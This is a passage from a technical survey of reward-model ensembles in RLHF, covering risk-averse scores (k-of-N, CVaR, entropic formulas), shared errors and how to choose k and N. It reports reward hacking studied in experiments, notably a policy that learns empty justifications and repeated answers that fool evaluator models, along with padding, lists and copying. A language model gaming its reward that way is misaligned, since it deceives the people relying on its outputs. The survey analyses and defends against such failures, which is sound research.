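The same approach can also justify optimism. If exp(r/β) represents the probability that a response is optimal, averaging it over p gives an effective reward of β log E[exp(r/β)], which exceeds the mean reward whenever the reward is uncertain. The caution therefore comes from assuming an adversary rather than from representing the uncertainty.

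### Setting caution by β or by rank

The adversary in CVaR can multiply the probability of any reward model by up to N/k without penalty, but no further. The entropic adversary can multiply a probability by any factor if the resulting fall in reward outweighs the penalty. CVaR therefore weights a model by its rank, while the entropic formula weights it by how low its reward is.

This matters most for rare disasters. In the earlier example, one reward model in a thousand gave a policy a value of −100 and the rest gave it 1, and the 1-of-10 score was about −0.01. With β = 10, the entropic score is about −31. A designer who fears rare catastrophes may prefer the lower score, but the score falls just as far if the −100 comes from a badly trained model.

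β also has to suit the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles the k-of-N scores and leaves the order of the responses unchanged, but the entropic formula is sure to preserve the order only if β doubles too. A designer who picks 1-of-10 knows roughly what share of the belief will count, whereas β = 0.5 could be very cautious or hardly cautious at all, depending on the spread of the rewards.

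Unlike k-of-N with k below N, the entropic formula satisfies the independence axiom for choices between single responses, because it ranks them by an expected utility, the mean of −exp(−r/β). Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR for heavy-tailed beliefs, where a few extreme rewards make the average of exp(−r/β) unstable, but they do not test it.

Some language-model research applies CVaR to responses instead of reward models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method from 2024, which maximises the average reward over the worst α share of a policy's responses. This can make very poor responses rarer, but it offers little protection against errors in the reward model, because a response that the reward model overrates won't be among the worst.

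### Reward models that predict a distribution

A single reward model can also predict a range of possible rewards. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) trained one to predict 19 percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and safety. The method, quantile regression, penalises errors unevenly. For the 5th percentile, a prediction that is too high is penalised 19 times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount, so the best prediction is a value that only 5% of the actual scores fall below.

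A second network takes the prompt as input and assigns a weight to each attribute. Each percentile of the overall reward, such as the 5th, is then the weighted average of the attributes' values at that percentile. This is accurate only if the attributes tend to be low together. If a response that is low on one attribute is often high on another, the combined distribution is too wide.

Hahami and colleagues describe this method as optimising the lower quantiles, but the policy's reward actually uses all 19, through the utility

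$$\mathbb{E}\big[-e^{-\lambda r}\big]$$

Low rewards count most because the exponential grows quickly as r falls. With λ = 1/β, this ranks single responses in the same order as the entropic formula.

Dorka trained two policies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, one on the mean reward and one on this utility. The cautious policy had higher 5th to 25th percentiles and about the same mean reward. Dorka used the same reward model to train and grade both policies, so the comparison shows that the optimisation worked but doesn't show whether people would have found fewer bad responses.

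The uncertainty in Dorka's model is also mainly aleatoric, because it represents variation in the scores that similar responses receive. If a response is unlike anything in the training data, the predicted distribution can still be narrow and wrong, so a model like this can't replace the ensemble in k-of-N.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) targets unfamiliar responses more directly. Its reward model predicts a mean and a spread for each response. It estimates uncertainty by comparing each prediction with those for other recent responses, and penalises the reward when uncertainty is high.

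*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model itself to be pessimistic. A policy selects responses with high predicted rewards, and the reward model is then trained to rate that policy lower. The paper warns that too much pessimism makes good policies look bad, so the agent never adopts them. It also argues that KL penalties add unnecessary pessimism, although Coste and colleagues found that a small KL penalty helped their ensembles.

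### Making uncertain rewards count for less

Another approach leaves the reward alone and limits how much an uncertain reward can change the policy. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its reward across the ensemble. Let r̄ be the mean reward, σ² its variance and π₀ the original policy. The best policy under a limit on the total penalty is

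$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{\bar r(x,y) - \nu(x)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)} - 1\right)$$

where β depends on the limit and ν(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. (The formula in the paper omits ν. The policy would then change if someone added a constant to every reward, although that leaves the underlying problem unchanged.) The larger the variance, the less a response's reward affects its probability, whether the reward is high or low. A variance penalty, by contrast, always counts uncertainty against a response.

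In the main ensemble experiment, Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same preference data and used them to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A larger reward model supplied the true reward. They trained 80 policies with the ordinary KL penalty and 80 with the variance-weighted one:

| Measure | Ordinary penalty | Variance-weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean true reward | 0.31 | 0.34 |
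| Variance between policies | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Risk of doing worse than the original policy | 29% | 5% |

The difference in mean reward is not statistically significant, so the benefit was reliability, which matters to a developer who will train and deploy only one policy. However, the two methods differ in overall penalty strength unless the variances average 1, and a stronger penalty alone could make the results more uniform. Comparing the method with ordinary penalties of several strengths would show how much the weighting itself contributed.

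Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, adapt the idea to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces each one according to how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's mean. One spurious reward can therefore distort the scores of the whole group. In their example, a user asks for a brief tip. The reward model gives a good answer 8 and a long, repetitive one 20, which raises the mean of the four responses to 9. The good answer is then 0.15 standard deviations below the mean and the repetitive one 1.66 above it, so training discourages the good answer and reinforces the repetitive one.

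Pan and colleagues' reward model also predicts percentiles, but they use the median as the reward. They calibrate the width of the predicted range on separate data and use it to set how much each response counts in the update. They report less reward hacking than with standard GRPO on three preference datasets. Like the variance-weighted KL penalty, their method reduces the influence of uncertain rewards without lowering them towards the worst case.

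### A minimum over policies

Adam Barla and colleagues take a minimum over trained policies in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They split the preference data into L equal parts and train one policy on each with a variant of DPO. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any policy assigns it, after correcting for each policy's zero point.

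Suppose that, for the shoe, one policy answers "six" with probability 0.6, answers "zero" with probability 0.2 and asks for help with probability 0.2, while another policy has probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If no correction is needed, the minimum is 0.2 for every action, and rescaling gives each a probability of one third. Asking for help becomes more likely than under either policy because the two policies agree on its probability.

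Rescaling is impossible for text because there are too many possible responses to add up their probabilities. Barla and colleagues instead draw a response from one policy and accept it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives that response, divided by the probability the sampled policy gives it. In the example, this accepts 60% of the draws. The more the policies disagree, the more draws it takes to get an accepted response. The main experiments use a faster approximation that takes the minimum one token at a time.

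At each method's best epoch, this approximation beat the starting model in 76.1% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons for Llama 3 8B and 87.2% for Mistral 7B, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two other methods designed to prevent overoptimisation. Under ordinary DPO, the win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped, while the ensemble's win rate levelled off with L = 2 on the 7-billion-parameter models and L = 3 on Llama.

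Training on separate data makes the policies more varied than changing only the random seed, but it gives each policy less data. On the 7-billion-parameter models, increasing L further made the results worse. According to the accompanying theorem, L should be the smallest value that makes the estimates reliably pessimistic, but the theorem's bound is far above the values that worked. For just ten prompts with ten possible responses each and a failure probability of 0.1, the bound is 33 policies.

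### Scores for different objectives

In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) use the entropic formula to combine scores that measure different things. They trained language models to answer medical questions, and a judge model checked each response against 5 to 17 criteria. RVPO standardises each criterion's scores across a group of sampled responses, then combines each response's scores with a *soft minimum*, which is the entropic formula with β falling from 2 to 0.5 during training.

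The table shows scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark of 5,000 questions, averaged over five training runs. "Best" is the highest score at any checkpoint in a run, and "final" is the score at the end.

| Rule | 7B, best | 7B, final | 14B, best | 14B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Soft minimum | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |
| Minimum | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
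| Variance penalty | 0.215 | 0.160 | 0.222 | 0.153 |

The soft minimum beat both the mean and the plain minimum at these sizes, with its clearest gains over the mean at the end of training. Its lead over the plain minimum at the best 14B checkpoint was smaller than the spread between runs, and the two tied at 0.180 with 3 billion parameters. Montero and colleagues chose the range of β on the 7B medical task without a separate development set, then used it unchanged at the other sizes.

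These results are not evidence about ensembles. If a response scores well for clarity and badly for accuracy, both scores can be correct, and the response has a real fault that the average hides. If one of five reward models for the same task gives a response a low reward, some of the models must be wrong, because they are all estimating the same quantity. Averaging reduces their independent errors, while the minimum can select the largest one. More data should also reduce disagreement among the reward models, but it won't remove a conflict between clarity and accuracy.

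In a test closer to the ensemble problem, Montero and colleagues added so much random noise to the judge's verdicts on one criterion that those verdicts carried no information. The minimum gave this criterion 2.10 times an equal share of the weight, while the soft minimum gave it 1.19 times. An ensemble member that often gives low rewards by mistake would gain influence in the same way.

### Between the minimum and the mean

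No published experiment seems to have trained a language model with an intermediate k, such as the average of the two lowest rewards out of five. The variance penalty and the soft minimum can also produce moderate risk aversion, but they weight rewards by size rather than rank, so their results do not establish how 2-of-5 would perform.

There is a reason to expect an intermediate k to behave differently from the minimum. If five rewards for a response are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the rules compare as follows:

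| Score | Average distance below the mean | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all five | 0 | 0.45σ |
| Average of the lowest two | 0.83σ | 0.55σ |
| Minimum | 1.16σ | 0.67σ |

If the models disagree equally about every response, a cautious rule lowers every score by the same amount on average, so it adds noise to the ranking without otherwise changing it. The minimum helps only if the models disagree more about responses that the ensemble overrates. Averaging the lowest two scores gives about 71% of the minimum's deduction and less than half of its extra noise.

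Testing this in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n experiment would take little compute, because they already scored up to 12,500 responses per prompt with all five reward models and the gold model. Trying k = 2, 3 or 4 would only require sorting each response's five reward-model scores and averaging the lowest k.

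## When the reward models share the same error

Changing k can help only with errors that differ between reward models. Suppose training leads every model in an ensemble to overrate long answers. To see how k-of-N handles this, write the reward that model i gives response y as

$$r_i(y) = q(y) + s(y) + e_i(y)$$

Here q(y) is the true quality, s(y) is the *shared error*, which every model makes, and e_i(y) is model i's *individual error*, which averages zero over the models that training could have produced. Since q(y) and s(y) are the same for every model, the k-of-N score of a response is q(y) + s(y) plus the average of the k lowest individual errors, and k affects only that average. The value of a whole policy splits in the same way.

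A low k helps only if the models disagree more about the responses they overrate than about others. Suppose a plain answer has a true quality of 1 and no shared error, while a padded answer has a true quality of 0.5 and a shared error of 1. The padded answer's mean reward is then higher by 0.5. The table shows the results of taking the minimum over five models, assuming that the individual errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the plain answer.

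| Standard deviation on the padded answer | Average minimum, plain | Average minimum, padded | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 1.27 | padded |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.92 | padded |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.34 | plain |

If the models' scores are equally spread for both answers, taking the minimum subtracts 0.58 from each, and the padded answer keeps its lead. (The digit agent trained on 1% of the images probably failed to become cautious for a similar reason, since its networks seem to have disagreed about the safe action too.) If the models agree more closely about the padded answer than about the plain one, taking the minimum increases the padded answer's lead to 0.85, so caution makes the problem worse.

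### How many models an ensemble is worth

Shared errors make the models' total errors correlated. If each of J models has errors with variance σ², and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance σ²/J_eff, where

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

This *effective ensemble size* is the number of independent models whose mean would be equally accurate. The formula comes from survey statistics, and Afrin and Shihab apply it to reward models. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 have an effective size of about 1.8, and adding more such models cannot raise it above 1/ρ, which is 2. In the earlier example of the optimizer's curse, averaging ten independent models lowered the apparent value of the best-looking digit from 0.25 to 0.15. With a correlation of 0.5, it would fall only to 0.21.

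The next table is for ten models with σ = 1. Disagreement is the average squared distance of the models' rewards from their mean, and the last column assumes normal errors.

| Correlation | Effective size | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Average deduction by the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.54 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.09 |
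| 0.75 | 1.3 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The variance and the disagreement always add up to 1, apart from rounding. So for models of a given individual accuracy, the ensemble's mean is least reliable when its members agree most. That is also when taking the minimum or applying the variance penalty lowers the reward estimate least.

In practice, errors can be highly correlated even between models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using 1,000 items that 100 people had each already answered. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Any number of similar judges would be equivalent to at most 2.6. All nine were wrong on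 51 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%) and far below the roughly 94% that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached.

Differences in item difficulty explain little of the correlation between the judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell to 0.06. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. These judges gave labels instead of rewards, and nobody had optimised a policy against them. But members of a reward-model ensemble usually have more in common than these judges did, since they often share a base model and preference data.

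### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that the shared error cannot be identified from an ensemble's rewards, however many models the ensemble has. If any function h(y) is added to the true quality of every response and subtracted from the shared error, every reward stays the same, and so does every statistic calculated from the rewards.

Suppose all the models give an answer a reward of 2 when it is written as a list and 1 when it is written as a paragraph. The list may be better, or the two may be equally good and every model's reward for lists may be 1 too high. Any rule that uses only the rewards, as k-of-N does for every k and N, has to make the same choice in both cases. Telling them apart requires information from outside the ensemble or an assumption about the errors.

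A search for high-scoring responses will exploit whatever error the mean retains. Suppose someone samples n responses, keeps the one with the highest mean reward, and knows that the mean's errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. Afrin and Shihab show that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overstatement}] \le \sqrt{2v\ln n}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{lost quality}] \le 2\sqrt{2v\ln n}$$

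The overstatement is how much the chosen response's mean reward exceeds its true quality, excluding any error that is the same for every response to the prompt, since that does not affect the choice. The lost quality is how much worse the chosen response is than the best of the n. Its limit is twice that of the overstatement because the chosen response may be overrated and the best one underrated.

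With ten models, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the limit on the overstatement is 1.75 for n = 16 and 3.22 for n = 12,500, the largest search in Coste and colleagues' experiments. With independent errors, the limits would be 0.74 and 1.37. Adding infinitely many models at the same correlation would lower the 3.22 limit only to 3.07. Actual losses can be much smaller than the limits. In simulations with normal errors, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the lost quality never exceeded 12%.

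The theorem covers the mean and other fixed weightings, but not the minimum, whose weights depend on the response. It also doesn't cover unrestricted policy training, which can lead the policy towards responses where the errors no longer average to zero.

### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles built from five public reward models, three based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. They measured quality with a separate reward model based on Llama. An ensemble of four models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. When choosing among 32 responses, it reduced the overstatement by 33% for one response generator and 46% for another compared with a single model, but it reduced the lost quality by only 10% and 16%. Averaging therefore improved the accuracy of the scores much more than it improved the choices.

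Another test compared the rules on 120 maths problems with known answers, again with 32 responses to each. The mean of all five models chose a correct response to 12 problems, the minimum to 13, and the single model that had done best on separate data to 9. None of the alternatives differed reliably from the mean. The test was not very sensitive, because the small model that generated the responses solved only 3% of its attempts, and 59% of the problems had no correct response to choose. The rules differed more clearly in how much they overstated the quality of the chosen responses. Every alternative did worse than the mean on that measure except a weighting based on the covariances between the models' errors.

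Earlier experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues give stronger evidence because they controlled what the ensemble members had in common. They built ensembles of five from 25 reward models of each size. In some ensembles, the members shared a pretrained language model and differed only in the fine-tuning seed. In others, each member came from a separate pretraining run, with different initial weights and a different sample of text.

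Reward models from the same pretraining run shared a large part of their errors. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average reward of 2.88. Other models from the same pretraining run gave those choices 2.63, and models from different runs gave them 2.35. The gap within one pretraining run was therefore 0.25, less than half the 0.53 gap across runs, and even models from different runs may have shared some of the error.

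The next table shows how often the chosen response beat one from the original policy, according to a larger reward model. Responses chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model won 85.3% of the time on summaries and 77.9% on dialogue.

| Rule | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Dialogue, same pretraining | Dialogue, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
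| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

The mean was the best rule in every column. On summaries, using different pretraining runs raised its win rate by 2.7 points, but switching from the mean to the minimum lowered the win rate by 1.7 points. With the smallest reward models, which had 220 million parameters, the minimum did slightly better than the mean on summaries with different pretraining runs, scoring 72.7% against 72.1%.

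In reinforcement learning, neither kind of ensemble was enough when the reward models were small and the KL penalty was weak. On the summarisation task, with a penalty coefficient of 0.01, policies trained on a single 220-million-parameter reward model had a final score of −1.78 under the larger reward model. The score was −1.31 for training on the mean of five models with the same pretraining and −0.82 for the mean of five with different pretraining. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean of the differently pretrained models gave −0.96, so risk aversion did not help. Raising the coefficient to 0.1 brought the first three scores to about −0.4.

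### Exploits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for changes in the trained policies' behaviour that the ensemble failed to prevent. They used reward models with 770 million parameters and different pretraining, combined by the mean, and found five such changes:

- On the dialogue task, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data for both preferred and rejected answers.
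- On the Reddit task, summaries became twice as long.
- The longest sequence that these summaries had in common with the original post also doubled, because the policy copied more.
- On a task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries of news articles became shorter.
- They also left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

Some of these habits were already weakly present in the preference data. Preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more, and optimisation made these tendencies strong. A reward model that learns "slightly longer is slightly better" will probably extend that pattern to lengths outside its training data, and other models trained on the same comparisons probably will too. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate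 it far from the training data.

These runs used the mean, so they do not directly show how a lower k would have performed. A lower k might have helped a little with lists, since only three of the five members produced as many lists as the ensemble when used alone. But with every member, summaries became much longer and numbers disappeared, so there was probably no member whose low scores for these changes would have affected the minimum.

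### A larger ensemble keeps the bias

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) studies the best policy for an ensemble's mean reward with a KL penalty, treating each reward model as an independent draw from the set of models that training could produce. It proves that as the number of models n increases, this policy's true reward approaches that of the best policy for r̄, the average over all possible training runs, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n. The ensemble's policy therefore becomes ideal if r̄ is the true reward, but if r̄ contains a shared error, the policy converges to one that exploits it.

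Similarly, under more cautious rules, if k/N stays fixed while N grows, each response's score approaches r̄ minus a deduction for the spread of the individual errors. The larger ensemble removes the randomness in which reward models were drawn, but the shared error remains in r̄.

The KL penalty determines how much a shared error changes the policy. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the penalty coefficient, and then rescales. If every model overrates a response by 0.5, its odds against a correctly rated response rise by a factor of exp(0.5/β). That factor is about 150 for β = 0.1 and 22,000 for β = 0.05, so halving the penalty can turn a rare exploit into the policy's usual answer.

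### Diversity before fine-tuning

One remedy is to make the ensemble members differ before they see any preference data, so that they share fewer errors. The pretraining experiment shows that this helps, but pretraining a language model several times takes a lot of compute. An option that takes less is to start from base models that different companies have already released.

These base models do bring different biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the one based on Google's Gemma gave its highest rewards to variants of "Love", and the one based on Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, those based on Llama systematically ranked words about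 individual achievement higher, and those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying language models before reward training, and reproduced it by training their own reward models with identical data and settings.

Reward models built on the same base model would share its bias. Reward models built on different base models would disagree, but their disagreement wouldn't show which one is wrong, and a low k would lower the scores of both "Love" and "Freedom". *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rank text from their own base model's family somewhat higher than other reward models do. If the policy and the whole ensemble come from one family, every reward model may also overrate the policy's style.

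Mixing families does not guarantee protection. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on school maths problems without giving it the answers. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty justifications, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and to repeat its final answer.

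The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators, the model itself and three from other families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. This average is already fairly cautious. If three evaluators give a solution a 90% probability of being correct and one gives it 1%, the ordinary average is 68%, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 29%. A single evaluator that gave these phrases a very low probability could therefore have lowered the reward a lot, but apparently none did.

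### Outside checks on quality

A few known answers helped much more than the extra evaluators did. When Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable throughout the extended training. With 1%, it declined only slightly. The policy could not distinguish these problems from the rest, so a trick that worked only when the evaluator lacked the answer could fail on any problem.

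Maths is a favourable case because answers can be checked exactly. For open-ended tasks, designers often measure quality with another reward model, whose errors distort the result. Afrin and Shihab show that if those errors have variance τ² and are independent of the ensemble's, they add exactly τ² to the apparent variance of the ensemble mean's error. The disagreement between the ensemble's members does not change, so the measuring model's errors look just like an error the members share.

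Two checks with independent errors solve this problem. The ensemble's error is measured against each check, and the covariance of the two measurements gives the variance estimate. On average, the checks' own errors add nothing to this covariance. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, a single check with τ² = 1 gave an estimate of 1.63, while two checks gave 0.62.

Independent checks are hard to find, however. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as checks. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them measured quality poorly on the open-ended prompts. The method would also need about 100,000 pairs of responses to give a useful guarantee, and Afrin and Shihab had 80.

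A shared error causes no disagreement, so checking only the responses on which the ensemble disagrees would miss it. A designer who suspects a particular exploit can test for it directly. For example, if people compare list and paragraph answers that have equal ensemble scores and mostly prefer the paragraphs, the ensemble overrates lists. Checking random samples of the trained policy's responses can also reveal exploits that nobody suspected.

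### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Another approach is to lower the reward of unusual responses whether or not the models disagree about them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this with a single reward model. They train a small second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the policy. The second network does this well on familiar text and badly on unfamiliar text, so the squared size of its error, α(y), measures how unfamiliar a response is. Best-of-n sampling then uses the score

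$$r(y) - \lambda\,\alpha(y)$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second network needs prompts and sampled responses but no preference labels.

Yu and colleagues trained it on responses to school maths problems (GSM8K), then tested it on GSM8K, harder maths problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table shows the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

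| Score used to choose | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BigBench-Hard. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward and choosing the most familiar response worked better than using the penalty, which reflects the weakness of the reward model more than the quality of the penalty. Some of the penalty's gain may come from formatting. In one example, it demoted a long, wrong answer that had ignored the required format.

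The second network's target and size both affect how well the method works. With a random network's features as the target, the best accuracy at n = 512 on GSM8K was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's own features. Larger second networks reproduced the features more accurately, but they did so on unfamiliar text too, which made them worse at detecting unfamiliar responses.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports a related pattern, in which responses that exploit a specially trained reward model appear as outliers in its internal representation. The paper measures how far a response lies from typical ones by Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the average of typical responses, scaled by how much they vary in each direction. Zhang and colleagues' penalty on the policy's average embedding, described earlier, uses a similar idea.

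A novelty penalty is easy to combine with k-of-N. The penalty depends on the response but not on which model scores it, so subtracting it from every model's reward lowers the k-of-N score by the size of the penalty for any k. Its main weakness is that it relies on the reward being accurate for typical responses. If all the models slightly overrate long answers within the usual range of lengths, the penalty barely changes those answers' scores because they aren't novel. It also lowers the reward for responses that are unusual because they are unusually good.

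## How to choose k and N

Changing k or N can change the agent's decision only if the reward models disagree. Mohammedalamen and colleagues leave both numbers to the practitioner because some applications need more caution than others. It helps to know how much disagreement would change the decision, which the practitioner can find with a short calculation under simple assumptions.

### The break-even spread

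Suppose the values that the reward models give a policy are roughly normal, with mean m and standard deviation s. The policy's k-of-N score is then

$$J_{k,N} = m - c\,s$$

where −c is the expected average of the k lowest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Teichroew (1956), in *Tables of Expected Values of Order Statistics and Products of Order Statistics*, lists the expected value of each ranked draw for samples of up to 20, and averaging the k lowest gives c. For 10-of-10 the low and high draws cancel, so c = 0.

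Suppose an agent can either guess, with m = 0.6 and s = 0.3, or ask for help, which every model values at 0.25. It guesses if m − cs is above 0.25, so it asks for help if s exceeds 0.35/c.

| Objective | c | Score of the guess at s = 0.3 | Spread at which the agent switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-of-10 | 0 | 0.60 | never |
| 5-of-10 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 1-of-10 | 1.54 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
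| CVaR at 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1-of-20 | 1.87 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

The average-case and worst-half agents guess, and the worst-tenth agent asks for help. Tossing a coin between guessing and asking doesn't improve any agent's score, because the mixture scores between guessing and asking.

Under the same condition, the agent guesses if the guess's lead over help, in standard deviations, is greater than c. Here the lead is 0.35/0.3, or about 1.17, so with N = 10 the agent guesses at k = 3 (c = 1.07) and asks for help at k = 2 (c = 1.27).

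A designer may find it easier to think about the share of reward models that rate the guess below help, which is 12% in this example. If the belief is normally distributed, the 5-of-10 agent guesses when that share is below 23%, the 1-of-10 agent when it is below 6%, and the 1-of-20 agent when it is below 3%.

### Beliefs that are not normal

If the belief has a different shape, its mean and spread are not enough to choose k and N. The guess has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3 in every row of the next table.

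| Values that the models give the guess | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 | 1-of-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| −0.3 from 10% of models, 0.7 from the rest | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.18 |
| 0.3 from half, 0.9 from the other half | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 from 10% of models, 0.5 from the rest | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When a small minority of models predict a bad result, the worst-half score is higher than under a normal belief and the worst-tenth score is lower, so the two settings differ most in the kind of case that usually motivates caution. With two equal peaks, even the 1-of-20 agent guesses, because the lower-scoring half of the models still score the guess above help. In the last row, the spread comes from models that score the guess unusually highly, and no k-of-N policy with a low k penalizes the guess for this.

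Hahami and colleagues take the success of variance penalties as a sign that the distribution of rewards in practical ensembles is fairly symmetric and has one peak. That may not hold on unfamiliar inputs, where a few models may extrapolate in a different direction from the rest. A designer who has the ensemble's predictions can sort them and calculate the score directly, without the normal formula.

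### How deep and how sharp

The ratio k/N sets how much of the tail counts. At a fixed ratio, a larger N makes the weight fall off more sharply at the edge of that tail. Under a normal belief, this also makes the agent somewhat more cautious, because less weight goes to the better models. For a ratio of one fifth, c is 1.16 for 1-of-5, 1.27 for 2-of-10, 1.33 for 4-of-20 and 1.37 for 10-of-50. As N grows, c approaches 1.40, the value for CVaR at 0.2.

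These small differences can decide a close case. In the break-even example, the guess scores 0.251 under 1-of-5 and 0.219 under 2-of-10, so the 1-of-5 agent guesses by a narrow margin and the 2-of-10 agent asks for help.

A sharp edge suits a designer who has to report how the policy performs on a specified share of the belief, such as the worst tenth. Usually there is no reason to care about the tenth percentile but not the eleventh, in which case a gradual edge is at least as sensible. A gradual edge also needs fewer models per draw. In Chen and Bowling's diabetes problem, the sharper objective was not clearly better.

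Raising N while k stays at 1 makes the agent look deeper into the tail, but with quickly diminishing returns. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. Their agent trains N networks to predict the long-run value of each action and uses the lowest prediction. For normally distributed predictions, they approximate the coefficient as

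$$c \approx \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The formula gives 1.56 for N = 10, close to the exact 1.54. On one task, in which a one-legged robot hops forward, the agent needed 500 networks to learn stably. Going from 10 networks to 500 only about doubles c, to 3.04.

An and colleagues traced the need for so many networks to a lack of diversity. Near the recorded data, the networks' predictions changed in similar ways as the action changed, so the networks disagreed too little about some unfamiliar actions. A training term that pushed them to respond differently to changes in the action cut the number required to as little as a tenth. If an ensemble seems too confident, its designer should therefore try to diversify it before enlarging it.

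*UNIQ* (2026) objects that adding networks increases pessimism uniformly and recommends using the computation for calibration instead. The coefficient is the same for every action, but it multiplies the spread, which varies by action. An and colleagues found that the deduction was much larger for random actions than for those in the data. The objection applies when the spread is a poor guide to the error, because a larger N then increases unwarranted deductions as well as warranted ones.

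### What five or ten models can resolve

Many designers, especially those working on language models, can train only five or ten reward models and use the same ones throughout, so the result depends on which models they happened to train.

If the values are normal, doubling the ensemble from five models to ten only slightly reduces how much the lowest value varies from one ensemble to the next, from a standard deviation of 0.67s to 0.59s. With ten models, the average of the lowest five has a standard deviation of about 0.37s, not much more than the 0.32s for the mean of all ten.

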